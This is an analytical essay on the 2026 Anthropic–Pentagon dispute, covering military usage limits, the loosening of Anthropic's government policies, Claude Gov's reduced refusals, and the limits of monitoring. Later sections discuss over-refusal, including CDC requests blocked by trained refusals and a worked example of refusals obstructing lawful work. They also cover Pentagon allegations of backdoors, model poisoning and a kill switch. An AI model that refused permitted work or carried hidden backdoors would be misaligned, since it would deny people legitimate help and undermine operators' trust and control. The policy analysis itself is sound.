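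Defenders can also point to other spending that a company interested only in profit might avoid. When the moderator of a 2025 conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations said a cynic would see Anthropic's talk of its mission as marketing, Amodei pointed to the company's years of research into how models work internally, which had no commercial value at the time. He also wrote that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. But both the research and the filters also help Anthropic's reputation, and the filters reduce the risk of a disaster that would be terrible for business.

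Anthropic also kept refusing after the designation. It could presumably have reopened talks at any point by accepting the clause, but it was still fighting in court in October 2026. This persistence is weaker evidence of sacrifice than its February decision because Anthropic had by then seen the results of refusing.

Anthropic's refusal, even if sincere, shows commitment only to the two limits at stake. The company loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in the same week. Because a company can hold firm on a few restrictions and be flexible about the rest, a customer or critic would need to know in advance which ones it will defend.

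## The government's objection to a supplier's limits on lawful military use

The administration's best argument is that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, whatever its motives and however sensible its rules. Elected officials answer to voters for the use of force, but a supplier with a veto does not, and it could fail troops in combat. The law already forbids the uses Anthropic fears, and a supplier that dislikes the Pentagon's terms can decline the sale.

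### Who answers for the use of force

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can outlaw a weapon or refuse to fund a war, but the public has no comparable control over Amodei, who answers to Anthropic's board. When Hegseth announced the blacklisting, he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

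Palmer Luckey, who founded the defense contractor Anduril, made the same case in an interview described in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026). He said that defense companies that go beyond what elected leaders decide are asking for a "corporatocracy". He would apply this standard no matter who is president, which is a large part of its appeal. Someone who likes Anthropic's limits might feel differently about a supplier that refused to let its software help defend Taiwan. A commentary in Fortune (2026) admired Anthropic's stand but called the situation "upside down" for a democracy, because the company could change its mind at any time.

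Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, took the argument furthest. Stratechery's summary of his view was that Anthropic's concerns are legitimate but its position is "intolerable". In a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, Thompson compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons. He wrote that if a private company had built the bomb and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have had every incentive to destroy the company. He concluded that Anthropic must either accept a "subservient position" or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

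Thompson's argument is awkward for Anthropic because Amodei himself says AI could soon decide wars. The more powerful Anthropic expects its models to be, the harder it is to justify letting one company decide their military use. But Thompson admits that today's models do not rival the US military, so his argument is about future AI. It also begins as a prediction of what a powerful state would do, which does not show that the state would be right to do it. Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, called the passage a "full-throated case for fascism". Gruber, a technology blogger, read it as a case against rule by corporations, but complained that Congress was absent from the dispute.

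That complaint weakens the democratic argument. The requirement that suppliers accept "all lawful uses" came from a January 2026 memorandum by Hegseth, not from a law passed by Congress. Hegseth is accountable to an elected president, but so were the officials who earlier bought Claude with the limits in place. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) notes that Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, held stock in Anthropic's rival xAI, according to his financial disclosures. The holding doesn't refute his argument, but it complicates the contrast between accountable officials and self-interested companies.

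In his February 26 statement, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The company's limits would not stop the Pentagon from using other software for either prohibited purpose. In February, however, Claude was the only AI model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"*. A supplier's refusal is much closer to a veto when the customer has no substitute, and the Pentagon had let itself get into that position.

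### Whether the law already forbids what is wrong

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, Anthropic's limits would forbid only what the Pentagon could not or would not do anyway. Michael told CBS News that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". He said the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge existing laws and policies in writing, but would never give a company a written promise not to defend the country.

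On surveillance, Parnell's claim is too broad. In an email to Michael, Amodei pointed out that US law does permit some domestic surveillance, and the brief from the ACLU and CDT explains how:

- **Old statutes:** The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena for certain data held by communications companies. It does not cover data brokers. The Pentagon maintains that the main law on foreign intelligence surveillance doesn't cover its purchases from brokers either.
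- **A narrow reading of the Constitution:** In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to demand seven days of a person's past phone locations. The Defense Intelligence Agency calls the decision "narrow" and says it does not address purchases.
- **Loose internal rules:** A 2016 Pentagon manual allows staff to collect "publicly available" information about Americans if they reasonably believe a departmental function needs it. The manual counts information that anyone can buy as publicly available.

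The military has used this freedom. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and trace where else one of them has been. The data includes phones in the United States.

When Pirate Wires (2026), a technology and politics publication, asked Michael about Anthropic's concern, he did not deny that the Pentagon buys data. He replied that AI companies also buy databases and "scrape the internet at mass scale", and added that domestic surveillance was a matter for agencies like the FBI and "not our business". He is right that AI companies also gather personal data, but unlike the government, they can't use it to arrest people.

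A supporter of the government can accept all of this and still say that Congress should fix the law. Amodei told CBS News that Congress should probably act eventually, but that it was slow and Anthropic could see the technology's effects first. The disagreement is about what to do in the meantime. A contract is a poor substitute for a statute, since it covers only one supplier's product and the supplier can later drop the restriction. Anthropic's limit is also unclear. The ACLU and CDT cite a report that the company did not object to Claude analyzing material collected under the foreign intelligence law, which can include Americans' messages. But Congress's failure to act is no reason for a company to help with surveillance it thinks is wrong.

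The claim that the law already settles the matter is weaker for autonomous weapons than for mass surveillance. Parnell called mass surveillance illegal, but said only that the Pentagon did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. According to CBS News, the restrictions on such weapons are internal military policies, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Michael told Pirate Wires that some missile defenses would have to work without a human in the loop. The Pentagon may have good reasons for wanting them, but it has stated only its current intentions, which can change.

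### What a supplier's veto could do in combat

Michael's most persuasive examples are attacks that leave little time to respond. He asked Anthropic to imagine hundreds of drones descending on a base where everyone is asleep, and then hypersonic missiles that leave 90 seconds to respond. By his account, Anthropic agreed to an exception for the drones but said the Pentagon should call whenever it needed one for the missiles. Anthropic called this account "patently false". Michael said 20 people in the room could confirm it, and he described the December 2025 meeting in a declaration to the court.

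Michael's general objection to exceptions was reasonable, regardless of who is right about the phone call. He said he could not foresee every case for a department of three million people. Even with permission for the drones, a commander would not know what to do about the next threat. Michael also told Amodei in an email that the military recognized no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

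Luckey raised a related problem in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). He said that if every supplier set its own conditions, planners would face a "patchwork" and have to check each operation against five companies' rules. An operation that depended on all five products would have to satisfy the strictest rule on every point.

*Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) compares Anthropic's terms to the "national caveats" that allied countries placed on their troops in Afghanistan. The pseudonymous author, who helped plan around those caveats in Kabul, describes districts with thousands of allied soldiers where only a small fraction could go on combat missions. The comparison supports the complaint about inconvenience, but it also shows that the United States accepted help with conditions when it thought the help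 was worth having.

Anthropic cannot switch off a running model, so nobody at the company could stop a commander from using Claude against a missile. The danger of a veto during a battle is therefore smaller than Michael suggested. The restriction would matter more when the Pentagon was designing a missile defense system, because it could not sensibly build one around software it wasn't licensed to use for that purpose. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, and the Pentagon would have years to find one.

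The limits also do not seem to have hampered the military in practice. Amodei said Anthropic had no evidence that the military had run into either limit. Axios reported that the Pentagon was still using Claude within Anthropic's terms after the blacklisting, and Michael said the Pentagon would extend the phaseout if cutting Claude off would endanger an operation.

Both sides invoked the safety of troops. Amodei told CBS News that he did not want to sell something unreliable that "could get our own people killed". Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was on the Pentagon's side of a similar dispute in 2018. He led Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, when protests by Google employees pushed their company out of the program. In *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026), he called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said that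 large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings".

Michael has compared buying Claude to buying an airplane, saying that Boeing and Lockheed don't tell the Pentagon where it can fly. The comparison works better against Anthropic's surveillance limit than against its weapons limit. The weapons limit resembles a manufacturer's warning that a plane will break up above a certain speed. The maker is well placed to know this, although an air force might still decide to take the risk. The surveillance limit is also partly about reliability, but it is mainly a judgment about what the government should do to its citizens, and building the model gives Anthropic no special authority on that subject.

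### Selling on terms, or not selling at all

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. After the California court ruled for Anthropic in August, Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He argued that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

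Amodei replied that in a free market "different folks can provide different products under different principles". Software companies routinely sell their products with terms of use, and the Pentagon had bought Claude under Anthropic's terms. Michael blamed Biden administration officials for signing the first deals without noticing 25 pages of restrictions, including one on planning strikes. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were also in place when the Pentagon awarded Anthropic its agreement in July 2025, six months into Trump's term. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security risk. By February 2026, Anthropic had agreed to give up most of the other restrictions, so the dispute was no longer about the full 25 pages Michael had complained about.

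A customer can still change the terms it will accept, so the Pentagon was entitled to demand "all lawful uses" in its next contract. Anthropic was also entitled to refuse. The court agreed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon switch suppliers largely answers AFPI's worry about an embedded supplier.

The government took its business elsewhere, and Hegseth also ordered every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. Days earlier, he had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to compel the company to supply Claude. A company is hardly free to decline when the government may either force it to supply its product or organize a boycott against it. A guest in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* agreed with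 the administration that political leaders should decide when autonomous weapons are ready, but said that "the punishment is the real question here".

Some of the government's supporters don't accept that a company may decline to sell. Thompson's choice between subservience and destruction doesn't include that option. Luckey said Google's withdrawal from Project Maven pointed toward Silicon Valley executives having more power over foreign policy than the president, although Google had only stopped selling. He backed the blacklisting and would have reacted more forcefully. Thayer's version of the argument is easier to defend because it leaves companies free to act on their principles, but it supports replacing Anthropic, not trying to cut it off from its other customers.

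### Sincerity as the problem

In its main argument, the government assumes that Anthropic's limits are genuine, as the company's defenders believe, and objects to them for that reason. Many of Anthropic's critics think the limits are for show, but a supplier that would abandon its limits under pressure poses little threat to the chain of command. Michael accused Amodei of having a "God-complex" and wanting "to try to personally control the US Military". At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but insisted that no supplier could hold a veto.

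Three days later, Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael told Pirate Wires that the two limits were "red herrings" and that Anthropic had leaked details of the talks to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over consumers who dislike Trump. These accusations resemble the critics' charge of safety-washing. If the limits were only advertising, the Pentagon had less reason for its fear that Anthropic might sabotage an operation on principle. The accusations don't strictly contradict that fear, since a company can believe in a rule and also advertise it.

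The argument from democratic authority does not depend on the insults, and even critics of military AI such as Khlaaf and Myers West share its premise. But they want agreed safety thresholds, while Hegseth wanted suppliers to let the Pentagon decide on each lawful use.

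## How the usage rules changed as the contracts grew, 2024 to 2025

Anthropic had been relaxing its rules for government customers for more than a year when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" in the fall of 2025. The company says so in its lawsuit, where it describes the looser rules to show how far it had gone to help. Sriram, summarizing the suit for Reuters, listed "loosening many of its standard restrictions" among Anthropic's claims. The reason for the changes is still disputed. Critics have a strong case if each change followed a customer's wishes. But if Anthropic made room for lawful government work and kept the same few bans throughout, its refusal in February 2026 is consistent with its earlier conduct.

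### Rules written without governments in mind

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which took effect on September 15, 2023, made no exception for governments. It prohibited using Claude to design or use weapons, break into computer systems, or track a person's location, behavior or communications without consent. It also barred businesses from using Claude for facial recognition, predictive policing or "battlefield management applications". US police forces could use Claude for office work such as accounting and for some data analysis, such as finding missing persons, but for little else.

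Armies and spy agencies had few uses for Claude under those terms, but Anthropic was already preparing to sell to the government. According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company began working in 2023 on the infrastructure, partnerships and regulatory approvals it needed to support US government operations. It also sought approval under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets cloud services for federal agencies. Critics can fairly say that the rule changes followed the sales plan, but the order would have been the same if Anthropic considered the work proper and had written its first rules with ordinary users in mind.

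Neither of the two limits appears by name in the 2023 policy. In the complaint, Anthropic says its policy has "always prohibited" lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight and surveillance of Americans en masse. That is true because the ban on using weapons at all covered autonomous weapons, and the ban on tracking anyone without consent covered tracking millions of Americans. The two limits mattered as separate rules only once Anthropic began narrowing the broader bans for government customers.

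### The June 2024 exceptions

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective June 6, 2024, contains the clause that all the later exceptions relied on. It lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that fit the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic must first judge that the contract's restrictions and other safeguards are adequate to reduce the potential harm. The clause names no use that Anthropic would refuse every government, and it gives nobody outside the company a say in the judgment.

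The new policy let Anthropic relax its rules for governments, but for everyone else it was stricter in several places than the 2023 one. Anthropic extended the ban on battlefield management from businesses to all users. It also banned helping a government decide what to censor, and using biometric data to infer people's race or political opinions.

That same month, Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to Claude for government* how it would use this power. It had put its Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet models in Amazon's online marketplace for US intelligence agencies and in GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud built for government work. It had also written exceptions allowing "carefully selected government agencies" to use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and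 warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. All its other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

The examples are among the most benign kinds of intelligence work, but they illustrate the exception and do not limit it. An analysis of where a foreign army is massing is both a warning and a list of places to bomb. The ban on weapons would presumably have stopped an agency from asking Claude to choose among those places, but it would not have stopped the agency from giving the analysis to someone who would choose targets from it.

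The exceptions applied "at present" only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* quotes terms that excluded any model that would "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" or that showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". Anthropic also said it would consider how willing an agency was to "engage in ongoing dialogue". An EA Forum critic said this would be lip service until the company had a proven way to rank agencies by how cooperative they were.

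In June, Anthropic's list of remaining bans did not include domestic surveillance, although the general policy covered it. By November, the terms banned it by name. This is slight evidence that Anthropic thought about the issue well before the Pentagon made it contentious.

Anthropic announced the exceptions together with the sales channel that depended on them. To that extent it plainly changed its rules to win business, and it acknowledged this when it wrote of "adapting our service agreements" to governments' needs. The change was also limited to one kind of work, and the public could see in June 2024 which limits Anthropic had given up and which it said it had kept.

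### Claude inside Palantir's platform

Anthropic and Palantir announced their arrangement with Amazon Web Services five months after the exceptions. It covered the Claude 3 and 3.5 model families, which had become available inside Palantir's AI Platform earlier in November. Anthropic supplied the models, and Amazon supplied the cloud computing and SageMaker, a managed service for building and running AI models. Palantir supplied the software that analysts worked in and the IL6 environment that hosted it.

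Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said Claude would quickly process complex data, "dramatically improve intelligence analysis" and help officials make decisions. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, promised "decision advantage" for the agencies' "most critical missions". He cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents, built with Claude and Palantir's platform, to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. He said Palantir was now giving the US government "and its allies" the same advantage. Dave Levy, who led Amazon Web Services' public sector business, spoke more generally about innovation in government.

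None of them mentioned weapons or the uses that Anthropic's terms ruled out. The companies came closest to stating a limit when they promised that Claude would help officials in "time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". That is consistent with a ban on lethal autonomous warfare, since a person still decides, but it would let Claude advise on almost any decision, including whom to attack. Sankar's insurance example shows that Palantir was selling speed. An officer who gets an answer in three hours instead of two weeks may have less time to check it, which strengthens Khlaaf's argument that human review is a weak safeguard.

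Anthropic had described the June exceptions as being for intelligence analysis, but the November announcement was about providing Claude for "Intelligence and Defense Operations". The range of customers had widened, though the rules had not necessarily changed again, since defense agencies also analyze intelligence.

The three companies did not announce a price. Competition seems to have played a part in the deal. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* notes that Meta had recently offered its Llama models to defense partners and that OpenAI wanted closer ties with the Pentagon. Anthropic was reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of up to $40 billion, and a foothold in a growing market would have helped. A Brookings analysis earlier that year had found a 1,200 percent jump in AI-related government contracts, although the military remained slow to adopt AI and doubtful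 that it would be worthwhile.

### The Pentagon agreement and the one-dollar offer

In July 2025, Anthropic made its first direct agreement with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The company agreed to work with the Pentagon to find and develop uses for Claude and eventually to design a prototype service. The agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years.

Contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show a closer relationship than the public announcements suggested. The records run to more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, and cover the agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

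The agreements also set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and brief them on military missions, threats and its plans for AI. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and what future ones might do, comment on its AI strategy, and send engineers and policy experts to tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a simulated crisis. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts, but it had agreed to let officials brief it on operational needs, so it may have known something about what its customer was doing. The records do not show how much officials told it.

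Awkwardly for Anthropic, the Pentagon hoped these exchanges would allow the companies to refine their models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that AI companies were proclaiming red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". She thought this cast some doubt on the limits the companies said they had placed in their contracts.

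The contract language does not fully support her inference. An autonomous system can be a supply truck or a program that repairs a network, and the same language appears in all four agreements, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic in particular intended. Anthropic's usage policy also prohibited lethal autonomous warfare at all times, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. Still, a company worried about autonomous weapons had reason to ask for a narrower phrase. The Pentagon later added deliverables to the project, but the government has redacted their descriptions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them came close to the limit. Anthropic did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract.

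In August 2025, Anthropic reached an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government. The agreement covered civilian executive agencies, Congress and the courts for a $1 fee. In *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government*, Anthropic said it hoped other companies would take similar steps.

At $1, the offer brought in almost no revenue, so the immediate payment cannot explain anything Anthropic did for these customers. The offer could still have a commercial purpose, since a software company may give its product away to get people used to it and charge them later. It also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to relax its rules further, because some of the civilian agencies that could now use Claude, such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), conduct surveillance as part of their work, and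 Anthropic's general policy still prohibited most surveillance.

### Turning away federal law enforcement

That same month, Anthropic revised the policy but left the restriction in place. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), published on August 15 and effective a month later, the company said it had rewritten the law enforcement section to make it clearer, without changing what it allowed. Police could still use Claude for office work and some analysis, but not for surveillance, tracking, profiling or biometric monitoring.

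Elsewhere in the update, Anthropic did relax its rules for ordinary customers, replacing a blanket ban on lobbying and campaign content with narrower rules against deception and voter targeting. Users had complained that the ban got in the way of policy research and civic education. Anthropic also added a section on hacking, because Claude had become better at working on its own and criminals had begun to exploit that. Anthropic therefore both loosens and tightens its rules, and customers' complaints sometimes persuade it, though their complaints about police surveillance did not.

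In September, Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* that Anthropic had recently turned down requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. Two senior officials told him that the company would not make an exception for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. The restrictions affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. This was a serious problem for some contractors because Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top secret work.

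The officials raised two complaints that would return in 2026. One official said Anthropic was making a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. The officials also worried that the company enforced its rules selectively based on politics and kept the wording vague enough to allow this. The charge of vagueness has some merit. As Albergotti noted, the policy did not define "domestic surveillance" for police work, whereas OpenAI prohibited only "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that it accepted legally authorized monitoring. But the officials gave no public example of Anthropic allowing a friendlier administration something it denied this one, and the policy had long been in effect.

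Albergotti also compared Claude with ordinary software, noting that an agency that buys Microsoft Office can use Excel to count weapons or pencils without asking Microsoft. He has a point about what buyers expect, and an agency that discovers a restriction after paying has reason to be annoyed. But Claude can do work that Excel users must do themselves, such as reading messages and suggesting who looks suspicious, so Anthropic has more reason to care how a buyer uses it.

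Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* cites a source familiar with the matter whose account was closer to Anthropic's own. The source said that agencies were using Claude for national security work, including cybersecurity, and that the policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance. On this account, Anthropic was willing to serve the security services but distinguished foreign threats from people at home.

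This episode is some of the best evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about surveillance. The limit kept customers from doing things they wanted to do, and Anthropic enforced it months before the public fight with the Pentagon. The company apparently wasn't seeking credit, since the story came from unhappy officials and Anthropic declined to comment. It also had something to lose, with the $200 million Pentagon agreement only two months old. Albergotti warned at the time that Anthropic's politics could eventually hurt its government business.

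The evidence is incomplete because nobody has said what the rejected work was worth. If contractors had no other leading model to turn to, Anthropic may have expected to keep most of their business anyway. The rule it enforced was also broader than the limit it later defended in its dispute with the Pentagon, which covered only mass surveillance. The general policy bans tracking a person without consent, which as written rules out helping the FBI follow a single suspect with a judge's approval.

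### The Pentagon's terms by January 2026

The clearest account of the later military terms is in Anthropic's complaint in the lawsuit, where the company describes a "government-specific addendum" to its usage policy and says it does not impose the same restrictions on the military as on civilian customers.

Put next to the earlier rules, the terms that the district court found in force by January 2026 show a clear direction:

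| Use of Claude | General policy, September 2023 | Government exceptions, June 2024 | Pentagon terms, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence analysis | Mostly banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Intelligence collection | Mostly banned | Not among the exceptions | Partly allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Banned | Banned if "malicious" | Allowed |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Banned with other uses of weapons | Banned with other uses of weapons | Banned |
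| Mass surveillance of Americans | Banned with other tracking | Banned with other tracking | Banned |

The change on cyber operations is the hardest for Anthropic to explain. In June 2024, it assured the public that its ban on "malicious cyber operations" still applied to the agencies receiving exceptions. A year and a half later, its military terms allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic could say that an attack on an enemy's network under lawful orders is offensive but not malicious. That distinction is reasonable, but a reader of the June announcement would hardly have guessed it. If "malicious" meant only "unauthorized", the ban did little to restrict cyber operations that a government chose to carry out.

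The rule on weapons is less clear. The June exceptions kept the ban on designing or using weapons, and Albergotti reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's policies still prohibited making weapons with its models. But Claude could support military operations, and Anthropic has not published the terms that distinguished this support from using a weapon.

The court gave no dates for the individual changes, so it is impossible to match each one to a contract. They came between June 2024 and January 2026, a period that includes the Palantir arrangement, the Pentagon agreement and the first months of the dispute over "all lawful uses". That record fits the critics' account, in which Anthropic granted a new exception for each new contract, but it also fits one in which Anthropic wrote broad military terms early and then signed several contracts under them.

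The main evidence that the two limits stood throughout is a declaration from Anthropic's side, which the government did not dispute. The published rules also support this, since every version of the general policy from 2023 on contained wider bans that covered most or all of what the two limits prohibited. The 2023 policy explicitly banned using weapons. The June 2024 version, however, banned producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them but did not mention use. Anthropic evidently did not mean to allow it, because it told government customers that month that its restrictions on the "design or use of weapons" remained.

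### How much the sales explain

Anthropic loosened its rules to win business, in the sense that intelligence agencies and the military could not have bought much without the exceptions. That alone is weak evidence of bad faith, because a rule that makes sense for the public may not make sense for an official with legal authority. For example, most people should not open strangers' mail, but a customs inspector may have to.

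The argument is strongest for the June 2024 exceptions, which Anthropic explained publicly and tied to legal authority and to models it considered less dangerous. It is weaker for offensive cyber operations, where Anthropic relaxed a restriction it had told the public it was keeping. The complaint justifies the looser military terms mainly by saying they make Claude more useful to the government. This suggests that Anthropic relaxed the restriction just because the customer wanted it gone, but does not prove it, because Anthropic may have had safety reasons that it did not publish.

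The two limits may also look like a fixed core only because they are the ones left. In June 2024, Anthropic named four restrictions that would remain, including those on lethal autonomous warfare, disinformation, and censorship. It did not rank them, and it did not mention mass surveillance of Americans. By February 2026, it had offered to give up most of its restrictions and was defending two.

This objection mostly fails for surveillance. In September 2025, Anthropic was already turning away customers over domestic surveillance, when it had little to gain from publicity, so it did not invent that principle for its fight with Hegseth. There is no comparable episode for autonomous weapons, where the only evidence that the principle came before the fight is the consistency of Anthropic's written terms.

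Anthropic has since made its public rules more specific. The company said in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8, that most of the changes clarified existing rules and drew on misuse it had observed in areas including weapons development and surveillance. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version in force since November 12, explicitly bars ordinary customers from developing or operating software for weapons' "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also keeps the June 2024 clause on government contracts word for word. After the company's dispute with the Pentagon, the public policy still does not identify any restriction that Anthropic has promised never to waive for a government.

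## Claude Gov, its use in military operations and what Anthropic can enforce

Anthropic relies mostly on its contract with the Pentagon to enforce its two limits on military use. This is because it trained Claude Gov, its line of models for national security customers, to refuse fewer requests, and the monitoring software it used cannot block any.

### What Anthropic changed in Claude Gov

Anthropic announced the models on June 6, 2025, in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using them, and only people working in classified settings could access them. According to the district court, the Pentagon had used them since March 2025.

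Anthropic said in the announcement that the new models were better at understanding intelligence and defense documents, interpreting cybersecurity data, and working in languages and dialects that matter to national security. It also said they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Anthropic built the models using feedback from its government customers, and suggested uses ranging from strategic planning and operational support to threat assessment.

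Claude Gov's better command of foreign dialects is uncontroversial, but its fewer refusals are harder to judge, because refusing is one of the ways a model prevents misuse. One innocent reason for the change is that a model trained for the public may treat a document stamped "secret" as a leak and decline to summarize it, even for an analyst with a security clearance. But Claude Gov also refuses less often on military operations and threat analysis, according to the complaint Anthropic filed nine months later.

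Anthropic said Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but the announcement gave no results. If Anthropic wants a model to accept some requests that ordinary Claude should refuse, it can run the same tests on both but can't expect the same answers, so the claim is less informative than it sounds. The complaint adds that Anthropic has never tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans, which supports its refusal to license those uses. It also means that the shared testing covers a model's general behavior, and Khlaaf and Myers West consider safety claims of that kind inadequate for military work.

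Anthropic also publishes a constitution that describes how Claude should behave and why, and uses it in training. The version released in January 2026 covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company acknowledged that some models it trains for specialized uses don't fully fit it. Claude Gov is closed to the general public, so the constitution as written does not cover it.

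That gap matters because, in the constitution, Anthropic instructs ordinary Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Amodei and critics such as Jacobine worried about losing that check when machines replace soldiers. Anthropic may well train Claude Gov to refuse in the same situations, but outsiders cannot tell from the constitution whether it does.

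### What training can and cannot prevent

A trained refusal works on a sealed network without anyone at Anthropic acting or even knowing about it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), for example, ran into trained refusals in 2025. This is not surprising, because a public health agency routinely asks about dangerous germs, and Anthropic trains and filters its public models against helping with biological weapons. In an email to the Pentagon during their contract talks, Anthropic pointed out that the CDC was using the commercial model and said the problem was "now almost resolved".

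The episode is poor evidence about a model that Anthropic built to refuse less. The worry behind the government's interest in the episode is more reasonable. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, said on a podcast that he had imagined "some refusal" leaving troops at risk in the next operation (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) also would not accept Claude unexpectedly blocking certain uses.

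The sensible precaution is to test the model for such refusals before relying on it. According to the district court, evaluators give each new model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. This testing should catch a model that regularly refuses military work, but it could miss a refusal that only an unusual prompt would trigger.

Anthropic could in theory train Claude Gov to refuse the two forbidden uses. That might work against an operator who openly asked for a plan to kill people with no human involved. But a model has only the information its user gives it. Someone running a mass surveillance program could send 100,000 separate requests, each to summarize the movements of one phone, and each would look like part of an ordinary investigation. Claude might also return a ranked list of targets when nothing in the request shows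 whether an officer will study the list or a program will pass it straight to a drone. A user can also claim that a human will review the model's work.

Stricter training could make Claude refuse many legitimate requests. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to a forbidden program, and Claude refuses 90 percent of those prompts but also wrongly refuses 1 percent of legitimate ones. Out of a million prompts, it would correctly refuse 90 and wrongly refuse 9,999, so more than 99 percent of its refusals would obstruct lawful work. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever forbidden requests are rare and look like permitted ones. The Pentagon would probably not accept such a model, and Anthropic has good reason not to sell one.

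### Monitoring without an observer

Monitoring could in principle catch some of what training misses, but on Claude Gov it produces only risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. An inspector with the right clearance could still use them to find an office with unusually high scores and ask what it was doing. However, the scores presumably stay with the government or its contractors, whose conduct the limits are supposed to restrict. They would have little reason to report a breach of a rule they had not wanted.

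Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. It said in its complaint that the policy gave it no special ability to "control, oversee, or second-guess" the government's operations.

That was helpful in a lawsuit over whether Anthropic might sabotage the military, because the evidence cleared the company of holding a hidden veto. But the same evidence confirmed that Anthropic had no independent way to check on its customer, which makes it much less helpful as an answer to the people who asked in 2024 how the company would know if an agency broke its rules.

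### The supposed kill switch

The Pentagon told the court in March 2026 that Anthropic could "attempt to disable its technology" or change how its model behaved before or during combat, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Michael had made similar claims in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, which set out the case for the designation. He wrote that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain backdoors. He also said on the podcast that a rogue developer might "poison the model".

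Anthropic cannot disable a running model because it has no connection to the model. The government's lawyer did not dispute this at a hearing that month, S&P Global reported. In April, Anthropic also told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

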